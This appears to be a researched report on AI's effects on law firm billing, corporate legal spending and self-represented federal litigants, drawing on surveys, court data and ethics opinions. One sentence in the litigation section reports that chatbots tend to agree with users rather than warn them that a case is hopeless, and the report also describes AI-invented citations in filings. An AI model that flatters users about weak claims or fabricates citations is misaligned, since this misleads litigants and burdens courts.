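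None of the firms expected to need fewer lawyers, and one had just hired its largest associate class ever. All of them were developing fixed fees and other alternatives to hourly billing, but none thought it could yet estimate the work on a matter well enough to price it reliably. Hourly billing was still profitable, and a firm that sets a fixed fee too low loses money on every extra hour, so the firms had little reason to hurry. They abandoned some pilot projects that did not produce the expected results.

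Half of the firms would consider taking on cheaper work they now leave to smaller firms, if AI let them do it efficiently. That would reverse mobile demand, the shift of work from larger firms to cheaper, smaller ones. The client might pay less and deal with one firm instead of two, and the smaller firm would lose the work.

One interviewee said that $10 million for AI was "not really that much money". That is 0.7% of revenue for a firm with 1,000 lawyers who each bring in $1.5 million, but 8% for a firm with 150 lawyers who each bring in $800,000. Smaller firms can buy finished products for much less, but they cannot easily afford to test dozens of tools and drop the ones that don't work.

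These interviews are probably about two years old, since the article cites an October 2024 survey as recent support. Robert Couture, who conducted them, is a former executive director of a large law firm. He spoke to the people in charge of the AI projects, who are likely to be optimistic about them. Their prediction that firms would keep the billable hour, raise rates and continue hiring has held up well so far.

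### Which firms use AI most

Wealth does not seem to make a firm use AI heavily. The career guide *Chambers Associate* sorted 64 firms into four tiers by how well associates thought their firm had integrated AI. Zhang and colleagues compared these tiers with the firms' 2024 finances where figures were available.

| AI integration tier | Firms rated | Revenue per lawyer | Profit per equity partner | Lawyers per firm |
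|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 10 | $1.30 million | $3.40 million | 2,030 |
| Excellent | 15 | $1.39 million | $3.78 million | 1,652 |
| Strong | 25 | $1.51 million | $3.50 million | 1,155 |
| Endorsed (lowest) | 14 | $1.61 million | $4.82 million | 1,410 |

Among the 41 firms with revenue figures, those with lower revenue per lawyer tended to have higher AI ratings. The correlation was 0.32, and one at least that strong would occur about 4% of the time if there were no real link. Differences in revenue per lawyer account for only about a tenth of the variation in the firms' rankings.

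Zhang and colleagues read the comparison as support for their theory that firms whose clients could easily go elsewhere have more reason to cut costs with AI. Firm size could also explain the result, since the top-rated firms are the biggest and can spread the cost of software over more lawyers. The ratings cover only the 64 firms that took part, and they come from associates, who see how often they use a tool but not whether it saves the firm money. The comparison also doesn't show who gained from the AI, because the revenue figures are from the year before the survey.

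### The United Kingdom

British firms have also raised their prices and profits. In a survey of the country's 100 largest law firms by the accounting firm PwC (Rose, 2026), profit per equity partner at the top ten rose 10.3% to £1.82 million, the strongest growth of any group. Fees per chargeable (billable) hour rose 2.6% to 6.6%, depending on the group.

| Rank by size | Fees per chargeable hour |
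|---|---|
| 1–10 | £509 |
| 11–25 | £381 |
| 26–50 | £308 |
| 51–100 | £264 |

The firms ranked 11 to 50 raised their rates substantially without a matching rise in profit, so the gains from higher rates don't always go to the partners. The top ten increased their share of the 100 firms' fees from 45% to 51% in two years, taking that share from the rest of the top 50.

Fees per hour can also rise when clients pay the same total. If PwC divides all of a firm's fees by all of its hours, a firm that finishes its fixed-fee work in 10% fewer hours would report 11% more per hour on that work. Fixed fees are more common in Britain than in America, so savings from AI could already be raising the British figures.

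Two-thirds of the firms have put AI into use, but only 8% say it has brought them a monetary benefit so far. The firms estimate that AI could eventually save about 18% of chargeable hours, up from 16% a year earlier. A firm that bills by the hour would have to raise its rates by 22% to earn the same fees from 18% fewer hours, equivalent to about four years of 5% annual increases. More than two-thirds of the firms fear that clients will automate work themselves or push rates down before then.

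Rose (2026), in *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending*, reports that four in five small and medium-sized British firms have set aside money for AI, and that they care more about raising profit than revenue.

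## What corporate clients have gained

A company can gain from automation if its law firms charge less for the same work, or if its own staff take over work it used to send out. Law firm accounts don't show whether either has happened.

Companies as a whole are not spending less on outside lawyers. Zhang and colleagues adjusted American law firms' revenue from business customers for changes in legal prices. The adjusted revenue was almost exactly on its earlier trend in 2023 and 5.5% above it by 2025. Companies therefore bought more outside legal work than the trend implied, and paid higher prices for it. Individual matters may still have become cheaper if companies had more deals and disputes than usual, or sent law firms work they would once have skipped.

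### What in-house lawyers report

The most direct evidence on savings comes from a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), a professional body for in-house lawyers, and Everlaw, which sells software for searching and reviewing documents in lawsuits. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value* covers the responses of 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries. According to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*, 59% had not yet noticed any savings from their outside lawyers' use of generative AI. Those who had noticed savings mostly described greater efficiency rather than lower bills.

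In-house teams were more positive about the AI they used themselves. A third of the American teams had measured cost savings, up from a quarter a year earlier, according to Pasternak's *In-House Teams Turn to GenAI for Efficiency*. Similarly, audit clients seemed to gain more from their own software than from their auditor's. Everlaw benefits from both findings about in-house teams, since a legal department disappointed with its law firms is a likely buyer of Everlaw's software.

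In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by Raconteur, 71% of law firm clients did not know whether their firms used generative AI on their work, although 59% of in-house teams wanted them to. Surveys of client savings are therefore hard to interpret. A client billed by the hour pays less if its firm finishes a contract in seven hours instead of ten, but may not know what the job would have cost without AI. If the firm saves the same three hours on fixed-fee work, it can keep the whole gain without the client finding out.

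LawFuel cites figures showing that 70% of in-house lawyers expect productivity gains from their outside firms' AI, but only 6% think most of their firms deliver them. A lawyer whose company saved money with only three of its ten firms would not be in the 6%, so some clients outside that group may have gained too.

Clients were still complaining a year after the Everlaw survey. According to Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), James Kachel, general counsel (chief lawyer) of the catering company Compass Group, said in November 2026 that its legal spending on several recent acquisitions had not fallen far enough, even though its law firms had invested heavily in AI. His wording doesn't rule out some fall in cost. The legal cost of an acquisition also depends on its size and on how many regulators have to approve it, so a company with a few deals a year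 would struggle to measure the effect of AI.

### Billing for hours that AI saved

American ethics rules already entitle clients who pay by the hour to a lower bill when AI shortens the work. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules of conduct, which state authorities adapt and enforce. Model Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees. The ABA's ethics committee applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), concluding that lawyers who charge by the hour must bill for the time they actually spend.

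In an example from the ABA Journal, an AI search takes 15 minutes and saves 20 hours, and the firm may bill only the 15 minutes. At $500 an hour, the client pays $125 instead of just over $10,000. The Texas bar's ethics committee took the same position on hourly billing in February 2025, and authorities in California and New Jersey have given similar guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026).

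The opinion stops firms from billing hours they did not work, but they can still raise their hourly rates as long as the new rates are reasonable. One test of reasonableness is what other local lawyers charge for similar work, so a firm that raises its rates along with its rivals runs little risk of having them judged unreasonable.

Associates at the largest American firms charge an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33% since 2023, according to data from the legal technology company Persuit in eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026). Partners' rates rose 29%. If AI has cut the associate hours on a matter by 25% since 2023, the client pays about the same for associates' work as it did then (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). If AI instead produced the 10% net saving estimated earlier from the student trials, the whole bill would have risen by 16% to 20%, though some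 of that increase only matches inflation.

Firms can also use the time AI saves to do more work for the same client. Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, told Bloomberg Government that it bills only the hours its lawyers work, so any time AI saves benefits the client. It also expects its lawyers to spend that time on "higher-value strategic work on the same matter" or on other clients' matters. If AI saves ten hours and the lawyers spend six of them strengthening the same client's case, the client is billed for only four fewer hours. The client may welcome the extra work but will find it hard to judge whether it was worth the price.

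The committee's reasoning is more controversial for fixed fees. If AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, the committee wrote, "it may be unreasonable" to charge the same flat fee as before. The Thomson Reuters Institute objects that this applies even when two sophisticated parties have agreed on the price in advance. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* supports the rule on hourly billing, because it follows from the contract, but argues that the committee was wrong about flat fees.

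A flat fee partly works as insurance, which is one reason to agree with the critics. Suppose half of a lawyer's contracts take 4 hours and half take 16, and the lawyer charges a flat $5,000 for each, which is ten hours at $500 an hour. If the lawyer had to cut the fee to $2,000 for every quick contract but could not charge more for a slow one, the average fee would be $3,500 for an average of ten hours' work. Most lawyers would then raise the flat fee or go back to billing by the hour.

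However, the time AI saves is more predictable than luck, so a lawyer can allow for it before quoting a price. The committee's approach most helps clients who rarely buy legal work and would not know that a job had become quicker. A large bank needs it less because it can ask several firms for a price.

### The banks ask for their share

In September 2026, Kaye Wiggins and Joshua Franklin of the Financial Times reported that Wall Street banks were pressing large law firms to cut fees because of AI. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes part of their article, and eDiscovery Today gives a fuller account.

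Citigroup now asks law firms that bid for its work to say how much they are saving with AI. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expects the cost of each transaction to fall significantly if AI has reduced the hours. Goldman Sachs has asked firms the same question and expects to share in the savings, according to people who knew of the request. Morgan Stanley's general counsel, Eric Grossman, said that by the end of 2026 the bank would put most of its external legal work out to competitive bidding and pay for it through fixed fees and similar arrangements.

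The bidding matters more than the fixed fee, because a firm has little reason to pass on a saving unless it expects rivals to offer a lower price.

Grossman thinks firms could stay as profitable by using AI to handle more matters and cut their costs. A firm that cuts its price by 20% needs 25% more matters to bring in the same revenue. One firm can take those matters from its rivals, but Morgan Stanley's law firms cannot all get 25% more unless the bank has a lot more legal work to give them.

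The banks have said what they want but have given no figures for savings so far. Citigroup also has a unit that lends to and advises law firms, and its view is more cautious than Meshel's. Almost half of the large firms it surveyed in 2026 said AI had already affected their pricing. But Gretta Rusanow, who heads the unit's advisory work, told the Financial Times that firms had not yet made a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing, according to HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work.

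Requests like the banks' are now common. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that AI savings come up in almost every pitch for work. Fiona Day, deputy general counsel at Lloyds Banking Group, said the bank asks firms whether they use AI and how much it saves. She also questioned why clients should pay £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost.

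Firms often cannot answer clients' questions about their use of AI. *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* (Engelland, 2026) reports that Ellen Hudock of the drugmaker GSK said the company asks its firms which AI they use, how they use it and how it generates savings. Firms usually replied that they were still gathering data. To measure a saving, a firm has to know how long the job would have taken without AI, and the large firms interviewed at Harvard could not estimate that well enough to set fixed fees. Firms also have little reason to hurry, because clients would use the figure to ask for a discount.

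eDiscovery Today's account of the banks' demands draws on Project Counsel Media, which compares the demands to asking for a discount because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. Legal bills kept rising through earlier waves of software, so the comparison is a fair guide to what may happen. But it is a weak argument against the banks, because a client who pays by the hour would get the saving without asking if rates stayed the same.

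AT&T, the American telecommunications company, is using its bargaining power in another way. It plans to cut its national list of law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20, according to LawFuel. Suppose its spending on those firms fell by 20% and 19 firms shared the remaining spending equally. Each would receive about 26% more than the previous average (0.8 × 30 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.26), so firms have a good reason to offer lower prices for a place on the list. The firms that AT&T drops would lose their income from it, and AT&T would have fewer firms to turn to if the remaining ones later raised their prices.

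### Clients who forbid AI and clients who insist on it

Large companies give their outside lawyers written guidelines on billing, staffing and confidentiality, and many of these guidelines now cover AI. At the conference Engelland describes, Barclay Blair, who runs AI innovation at the law firm DLA Piper, said that clients are asking for contradictory things. Some want to know how AI will meet specific savings targets. Others forbid firms to use it without explicit permission, or want a guarantee that the models are unbiased. Some have said they will not pay for certain services if AI performs them.

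Client guidelines that bar payment for work done with AI can backfire. Suppose a task takes an associate ten hours by hand, or one hour with AI, including checking. At $500 an hour, the firm earns $5,000 for doing it by hand and nothing for using AI, so it does the task by hand. The client would be better off paying $500 for the hour of AI-assisted work. Refusing to pay for that hour works only if the client also refuses to pay for the same task done by hand.

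Sergey Polak of Ropes & Gray said that some clients have begun asking for invoices that show which tasks involved AI and how much time or money it saved. Such invoices would give companies the evidence they now lack, as long as the firm honestly estimates how long the work would have taken without AI.

These guidelines also bear on the prediction by Zhang and colleagues that premium firms can raise their prices when cheaper rivals adopt AI. The prediction assumes that clients who forbid AI care less about price. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Government that only a few of its clients caution against AI, and that those clients handle sensitive data in financial services and healthcare. But the clients pressing hardest for savings include banks and a drugmaker, so companies with sensitive data evidently still care about their legal bills.

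This evidence against the assumption is weak because the model allows permission to vary by matter. A bank could forbid AI on its largest deals and demand savings on everything else. Grossman also said that Morgan Stanley would keep paying large sums for the judgment of the best lawyers.

Companies are often more willing to use AI themselves than to trust others with it. Norton Rose Fulbright surveyed more than 400 American general counsel and in-house litigation staff in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that 64% of the companies were using customised generative AI, and that a Norton Rose Fulbright partner described considerable concern about outside lawyers' use of it.

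### Slow progress towards fixed fees

Most companies have not followed Morgan Stanley. Best Law Firms' *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?* describes a survey by BigHand, which sells software to law firms. Nearly half of respondents said demand for budgets and alternatives to hourly billing was increasing, but firms were changing their pricing only slowly. More than 70% of the firms that Best Law Firms surveyed offer some alternative, typically flat fees for routine work.

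AI saves time most reliably on routine work, so firms are fixing prices on the matters where they stand to gain the most. If a company agreed a flat fee for standard employment contracts in 2023 and has not renegotiated it, its law firm's margin on that work has probably grown. Kirsten Maslen of Thomson Reuters told Raconteur that AI was not yet lowering prices on a large scale and could protect a firm's margin on fixed-fee work. *AI Adoption Pushes Law Firms Toward Alternative Fees* attributes the pace of change more to competition and clients' bargaining power than to the technology.

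### Doing the work in-house

Clients can keep legal work in-house instead of waiting for firms to lower their prices. *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) reports that 65% of corporate legal departments in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Harbor had deliberately done so over the previous two years. The share that expected to spend more on outside lawyers fell from 58% to 37%. Harbor's figures don't show how much work stayed in-house or whether AI was the reason. Law firms' rising rates alone could have led companies to send them less work.

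*The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real* (Brown, 2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to the Everlaw survey expected to rely less on outside lawyers. According to Law360, 78% saw a chance to bring drafting in-house, 71% contract management and 62% research, but only 29% saw a chance to do so with parts of mergers or litigation. This fits the theory that clients can most easily take over tasks that they can separate from the rest of a matter.

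Whether a company should go further depends on the make-or-buy threshold, the number of jobs a year above which in-house work is cheaper. The invented figures below are for a company that needs lawyers to review its supplier contracts.

| | Law firm's price per contract | In-house cost per contract | Yearly fixed cost in-house | Contracts a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 | 100 |
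| AI lowers only the company's costs | $3,000 | $500 | $150,000 | 60 |
| The law firm also cuts its price | $2,000 | $500 | $150,000 | 100 |
| The law firm raises its price | $3,500 | $500 | $150,000 | 50 |

Before AI, a company with 70 contracts a year would send them to a law firm. With AI, it would review them itself unless the firm cut its price. Most firms have been raising their rates, so the last row is closest to the present, unless AI has reduced the firm's hours per contract by more than its rate rose. The threshold applies to one category of work at a time, so the same company could review its own contracts and still hire a firm for every lawsuit.

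In January 2026, AT&T set up LegalEdge, a unit of about 38 people that relies heavily on AI. The unit has taken over nearly all of the company's legal research and e-discovery, according to eDiscovery Today (2026), and on some matters it does 20% to 25% of the work that AT&T used to send almost entirely to law firms and technology providers. It worked on nearly 100 matters in its first six months, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T LegalEdge Handles Nearly 100 Matters in Its First Six Months* (2026). AT&T is also working with OpenAI on tools for its legal department, according to Law360 Pulse's *AT&T Partners With OpenAI For Legal Dept. Revamp*.

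The public figures do not show whether LegalEdge has saved AT&T money. If each member of the unit costs $200,000 a year, the unit costs $7.6 million a year before software. To cover that, it would have to replace about 12,700 hours of outside work a year at $600 an hour, or about 330 hours per person. LawFuel reports that AT&T has moved "thousands of hours" to the unit, which could be more or less than the 12,700 needed. The extra cost is lower if some of the staff already worked for AT&T.

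Ford is also hiring more in-house lawyers and sending less work out where AI makes that cheaper, according to its general counsel, Steven Croley. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes a similar shift among British companies. In *Ford Motor GC to Law Firms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Croley wrote that it was not yet clear whether companies or their outside lawyers would use AI better. Outside firms have the advantage of learning from many clients.

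### Why the number of in-house lawyers has not jumped

If many companies were doing what Ford is doing, lawyers should be moving from law firms to client companies. Zhang and colleagues looked for this shift in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. They calculated what share of lawyers employed by private organisations worked outside the legal industry. They left out partners and the self-employed so that they compared only employees.

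| Year | In-house share of privately employed lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 22.8% |
| 2019 | 28.7% |
| 2024 | 29.0% |

Almost all of the rise came before generative AI. The share climbed sharply between 2013 and 2016, though a change in how the survey classified industries in 2013 may account for part of that. It then stayed fairly flat, dipped when law firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and recovered.

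In 2024 the share was about three percentage points lower than if the 2010–2019 trend had continued, but about two points higher than if the flatter 2016–2022 trend had. With partners and the self-employed included, the share was 19.8% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2024, again with no clear change after 2022.

Zhang and colleagues also compared in-house and law firm employment within each state. The ratio of in-house to law firm lawyers was about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2019, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 6% fall to a 14% rise. Industries that adopted AI faster did not add more in-house lawyers. That test is weak because it counts AI use anywhere in a company, so a bank that uses AI to detect fraud would count as an adopter even if its lawyers never used it.

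The data rule out a mass move of lawyers into client companies by 2024, but a smaller move could easily have gone undetected. The survey includes only about 1,600 in-house lawyers a year in the 42 states studied, so a change of one percentage point in their share could be due to chance.

Companies can also do more legal work in-house without hiring another lawyer. Suppose a company has three in-house lawyers who each work 1,800 hours a year, and AI saves them 10% of their time. The same three lawyers can spend those 540 hours on work that the company used to send to a law firm, which at $600 an hour would have cost $324,000. The company saves that money, and the law firm loses the work.

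Some of the people who take over the work are not lawyers. LegalEdge includes paralegals, e-discovery specialists and legal operations staff, who manage a legal department's budgets and systems. None of them would appear in a count of lawyers, and neither would a purchasing manager who uses AI to check a supplier's standard terms, even if a law firm used to do that work.

The figures also end a year before LegalEdge opened, when AI was much worse at completing whole pieces of legal work. The Census Bureau normally publishes each year's survey the following autumn, so any effect of Ford's hiring in 2026 would not show up until late 2027.

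## People without lawyers, and the courts

Companies bargain with their law firms over the value of saved time, but the tenant with the broken heating has no law firm. Low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their substantial legal problems, up from 86% five years earlier, according to Law360's *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*. The article also cites a 2021 survey that found people at every income level struggling to get legal help. The World Justice Project, which compares legal systems, ranks the United States last of the 47 wealthiest countries for affordable and accessible civil justice.

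One side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year, according to Engstrom and Engstrom's *The Making of the Access to Justice (A2J) Crisis*. They add that tens of millions more people have legal problems and take no formal action.

A chatbot can do more for these people than an online form, because it answers questions about their own situation and drafts whatever document they ask for. It is hard to know how many people use one this way. According to estimates used by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT had roughly 40 million weekly users in fiscal 2023, 150 million in 2024 and 490 million in 2025, but those people ask about all kinds of things. A tenant who asks ChatGPT whether she may withhold rent, and then settles with her landlord, leaves no public record, so most of the evidence comes from court filings.

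### More people suing on their own

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the American federal courts since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. (The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September.) They also used software to check a sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, for AI-written text.

| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Complaints with AI-written text |
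|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

Almost all of the new self-represented litigants are plaintiffs. The number of people suing without a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number defending themselves fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The rise is widespread, with the 2025 count higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states.

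The 18% figure is the share of all sampled complaints that contain AI-written text, including complaints written by lawyers, so it does not measure how many self-represented people use AI. The sample came from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it contains too few complaints from people without lawyers. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18%.

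AI detectors can be badly wrong about legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the later rise in flagged complaints.

The Stanford researchers set up their own detector using filings from before ChatGPT and filings that judges had criticised for invented citations, which are almost certainly AI-written. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same proportion for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection cases.

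### A comparison with prisoners

AI text in complaints shows that people use AI to write them, but not that they would have stayed out of court without it. Zhang and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. Prisoners mostly represent themselves, and few can use a chatbot freely.

The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the self-represented share among non-prisoners and subtracts the change among prisoners in the same district and year. If a court raised its filing fee, changed how its clerks recorded cases or built up a backlog, that would affect both groups, and the subtraction would remove the effect. The remaining difference reflects whatever affected non-prisoners differently.

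The non-prisoner share rose 5.2 points between fiscal 2022 and 2025, while the prisoner share fell slightly. The estimated difference between the two changes is 6.6 points, or 5.7 after removing the slow trend in the gap between the groups before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues also measured three-year changes from false start years between 2008 and 2020. These ranged from −1.7 to +2.4 points, compared with +4.6 for the actual start.

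Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About 90% of them already represent themselves, so that share has little room to rise. Many events, such as a wave of consumer debt or a change in how the government enforces civil rights law, could also affect other people but not prisoners' petitions, and subtracting the change among prisoners does not remove those effects.

In 2025 the government detained many more immigrants, and detainees filed petitions asking courts to release them. Federal immigration cases reached 12,479 that year, compared with an average of 3,316 before 2023. The case counts and rates that Zhang and colleagues publish imply that immigration accounts for about an eighth of the increase in self-represented plaintiffs, and AI probably had little to do with that part of the increase.

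Civil rights cases account for about 60% of the increase, and various suits under other federal statutes account for another fifth. In these cases the plaintiff usually has to write out what happened and why it broke the law, so a chatbot can save a lot of effort.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
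| Property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Small claims filings in California did not rise. The claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear at the hearing, so AI saves little drafting work. If people were simply getting into more disputes, small claims should have grown too.

### Debt and politics as rival explanations

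*A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Georgetown Law, 2026) argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much to AI. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had also dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had stopped bringing new cases. People whom the government used to protect may have had to sue for themselves.

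The debt explanation fits the federal records poorly. People sued over unpaid debts would appear as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Poorer litigants can ask the court to waive its fee. *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson's study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver dropped from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Combined with the study's quarterly counts, those shares imply that filings with a waiver rose by about 30% and filings without one by about 70%. Poorer people were suing more often, but they were not the main source of the growth.

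Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that self-represented federal filings also rose during the Great Recession. They rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, compared with 86% in the three years to 2025 in the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The political explanation is harder to dismiss, because most of the growth was in civil rights cases and filings jumped most in 2025. But the self-represented share of civil rights cases had already reached 31.6% in fiscal 2024, which ended four months before the new administration took office. So about 5.5 points of the 12.4-point increase came too early for the change of government to have caused them. The remaining seven points came in the year when ChatGPT's users tripled and federal enforcement shrank, and national figures cannot separate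 their effects. Surveying new plaintiffs about why they sued would help.

### Whether people gain by suing

Very few people win a federal lawsuit without a lawyer, with or without AI. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days of filing, counting only those filed at least 180 days before their data stopped. Otherwise, recent years would contain only the cases that ended quickly.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before ChatGPT | After |
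|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law sees these figures as good news because people lost less often and settled more often. But plaintiffs whose cases are dismissed usually get nothing either, and a rise in dismissals offset half of the drop in losses. The share of cases that ended in a loss or a dismissal fell from 79% to 76%.

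A three-point improvement is small, but the number of cases doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. For every extra person who settled, two or three more had their cases dismissed. Filing a federal case costs $405. If 23% of plaintiffs settle, the average settlement has to be about $1,800 to cover all the plaintiffs' filing fees, not counting anyone's time. The court records don't include settlement amounts.

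Some of those settlements may reflect the cost of a defence more than the strength of the claim. A company that would spend $10,000 to get a hopeless case dismissed saves money by paying the plaintiff $3,000 to drop it. The plaintiff is better off, but has not enforced a legal right.

Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights and other statutory cases. He scored each for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses, then compared those that looked AI-written with others filed in the same period. Courts had dismissed 61.1% of the finished cases with AI-like complaints and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-like complaints cited more law, about 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but 47.8% of them ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others.

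Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons. Chatbots are good at adding citations, but judges want specific facts that make the claim plausible. Easier drafting also brings in weaker cases that used to be too much trouble to file. And a chatbot tends to agree with its user, whereas a lawyer will often tell a client when a case is hopeless.

Part of the gap may come from timing. AI-like complaints became more common each year, so they are newer on average. Any newer case that has already ended must have ended quickly, and dismissal is one of the quickest ways for a case to end. Shah and Levy avoid this problem with their 180-day rule, and they found only a small rise in dismissals across all self-represented cases. The win rates of 6.4% and 8.4% come from about three wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, which is too few to show a real difference.

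Law360 Pulse describes people who sued without lawyers and had different results. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the cases. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI and recently defeated part of a motion to dismiss. In another case, a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints that opposing counsel thought were AI-drafted. The court struck out most of them and then threw out her whole case. James Tyminski, whose firm represents the defendant, thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

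Zhong's alternative was not to sue, so even a modest chance of success is a gain. The woman, however, may have had a claim that an injury lawyer would have taken for a share of the winnings, in which case using AI cost her money. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of other complaints, so many of the users are probably newcomers like Zhong. It is unclear how many of them could have found a lawyer.

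### What judges and opponents pay

The average case also became more work for the court. A docket entry records one event in a case, such as a motion, a reply or an order. Shah and Levy counted the entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. The total per court was 158% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than before ChatGPT, and entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The number of cases per court must therefore have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.87), so roughly two-thirds of the growth in entries came from more cases and one-third from more entries per case.

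Entries per case also rose 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. Lawyers probably file more when drafting costs less, as in the earlier example of two companies that spend their savings on extra motions.

Total civil filings in 2025 were 14.4% above their average before ChatGPT. Federal courts cannot hire more judges to handle the increase, because Congress fixes the number of judges, and interim guidance from the courts' governing body forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions. If American judges could use an assistant like JudgeGPT and gained as much as Pakistan's judges did, 6.3%, the gain would cover less than half of the increase.

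So far, other litigants do not seem to be waiting longer. Cases with and without lawyers were ending at about the same pace as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff must be absorbing the extra work, perhaps by spending less time on each filing, which would not show up in the length of a case.

Judges have complained about the volume of filings. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one suit, saying that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". In British Columbia, the appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Invented citations add to the work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites an estimate of 712 court decisions worldwide that deal with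 them, about 90% of them from 2025. Lawyers and even judges have made the same mistake, so people without lawyers account for only part of that total.

Lawsuits that people write themselves with AI cost their opponents legal fees. According to the lawyers in Lee (2026), *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, companies that collect mortgage payments face a wave of these suits, with fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at the firm Stradley Ronon advise companies to control costs by assessing every such case early and in the same way.

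If defendants pay for 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour in each of the 18,280 extra self-represented cases in 2025, the total is roughly $183 million a year. That is a small sum for American business and a new source of income for defence lawyers, but the burden is uneven. A small landlord or shop might pay $10,000 to defeat a claim that took an evening to write, and taxpayers pay when the defendant is a federal agency.

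Cheap drafting also helps the companies that sue people. Georgetown Law points out that debt collectors use AI in state courts, where they win most cases because the other side never responds. State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, so this could matter more to people without lawyers than anything in the federal figures. In the Los Angeles audit by Worledge and colleagues, 32% of the default judgments contained mistakes that someone should have corrected before the court granted them. If collectors file more cases and the court's staff still have four minutes for each, more people will owe money because of uncaught mistakes.

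### Whether lawyers lose clients

The earlier model predicts that self-representation will attract both people who would otherwise have given up and people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The first group takes no income from lawyers and creates paid work for defence lawyers.

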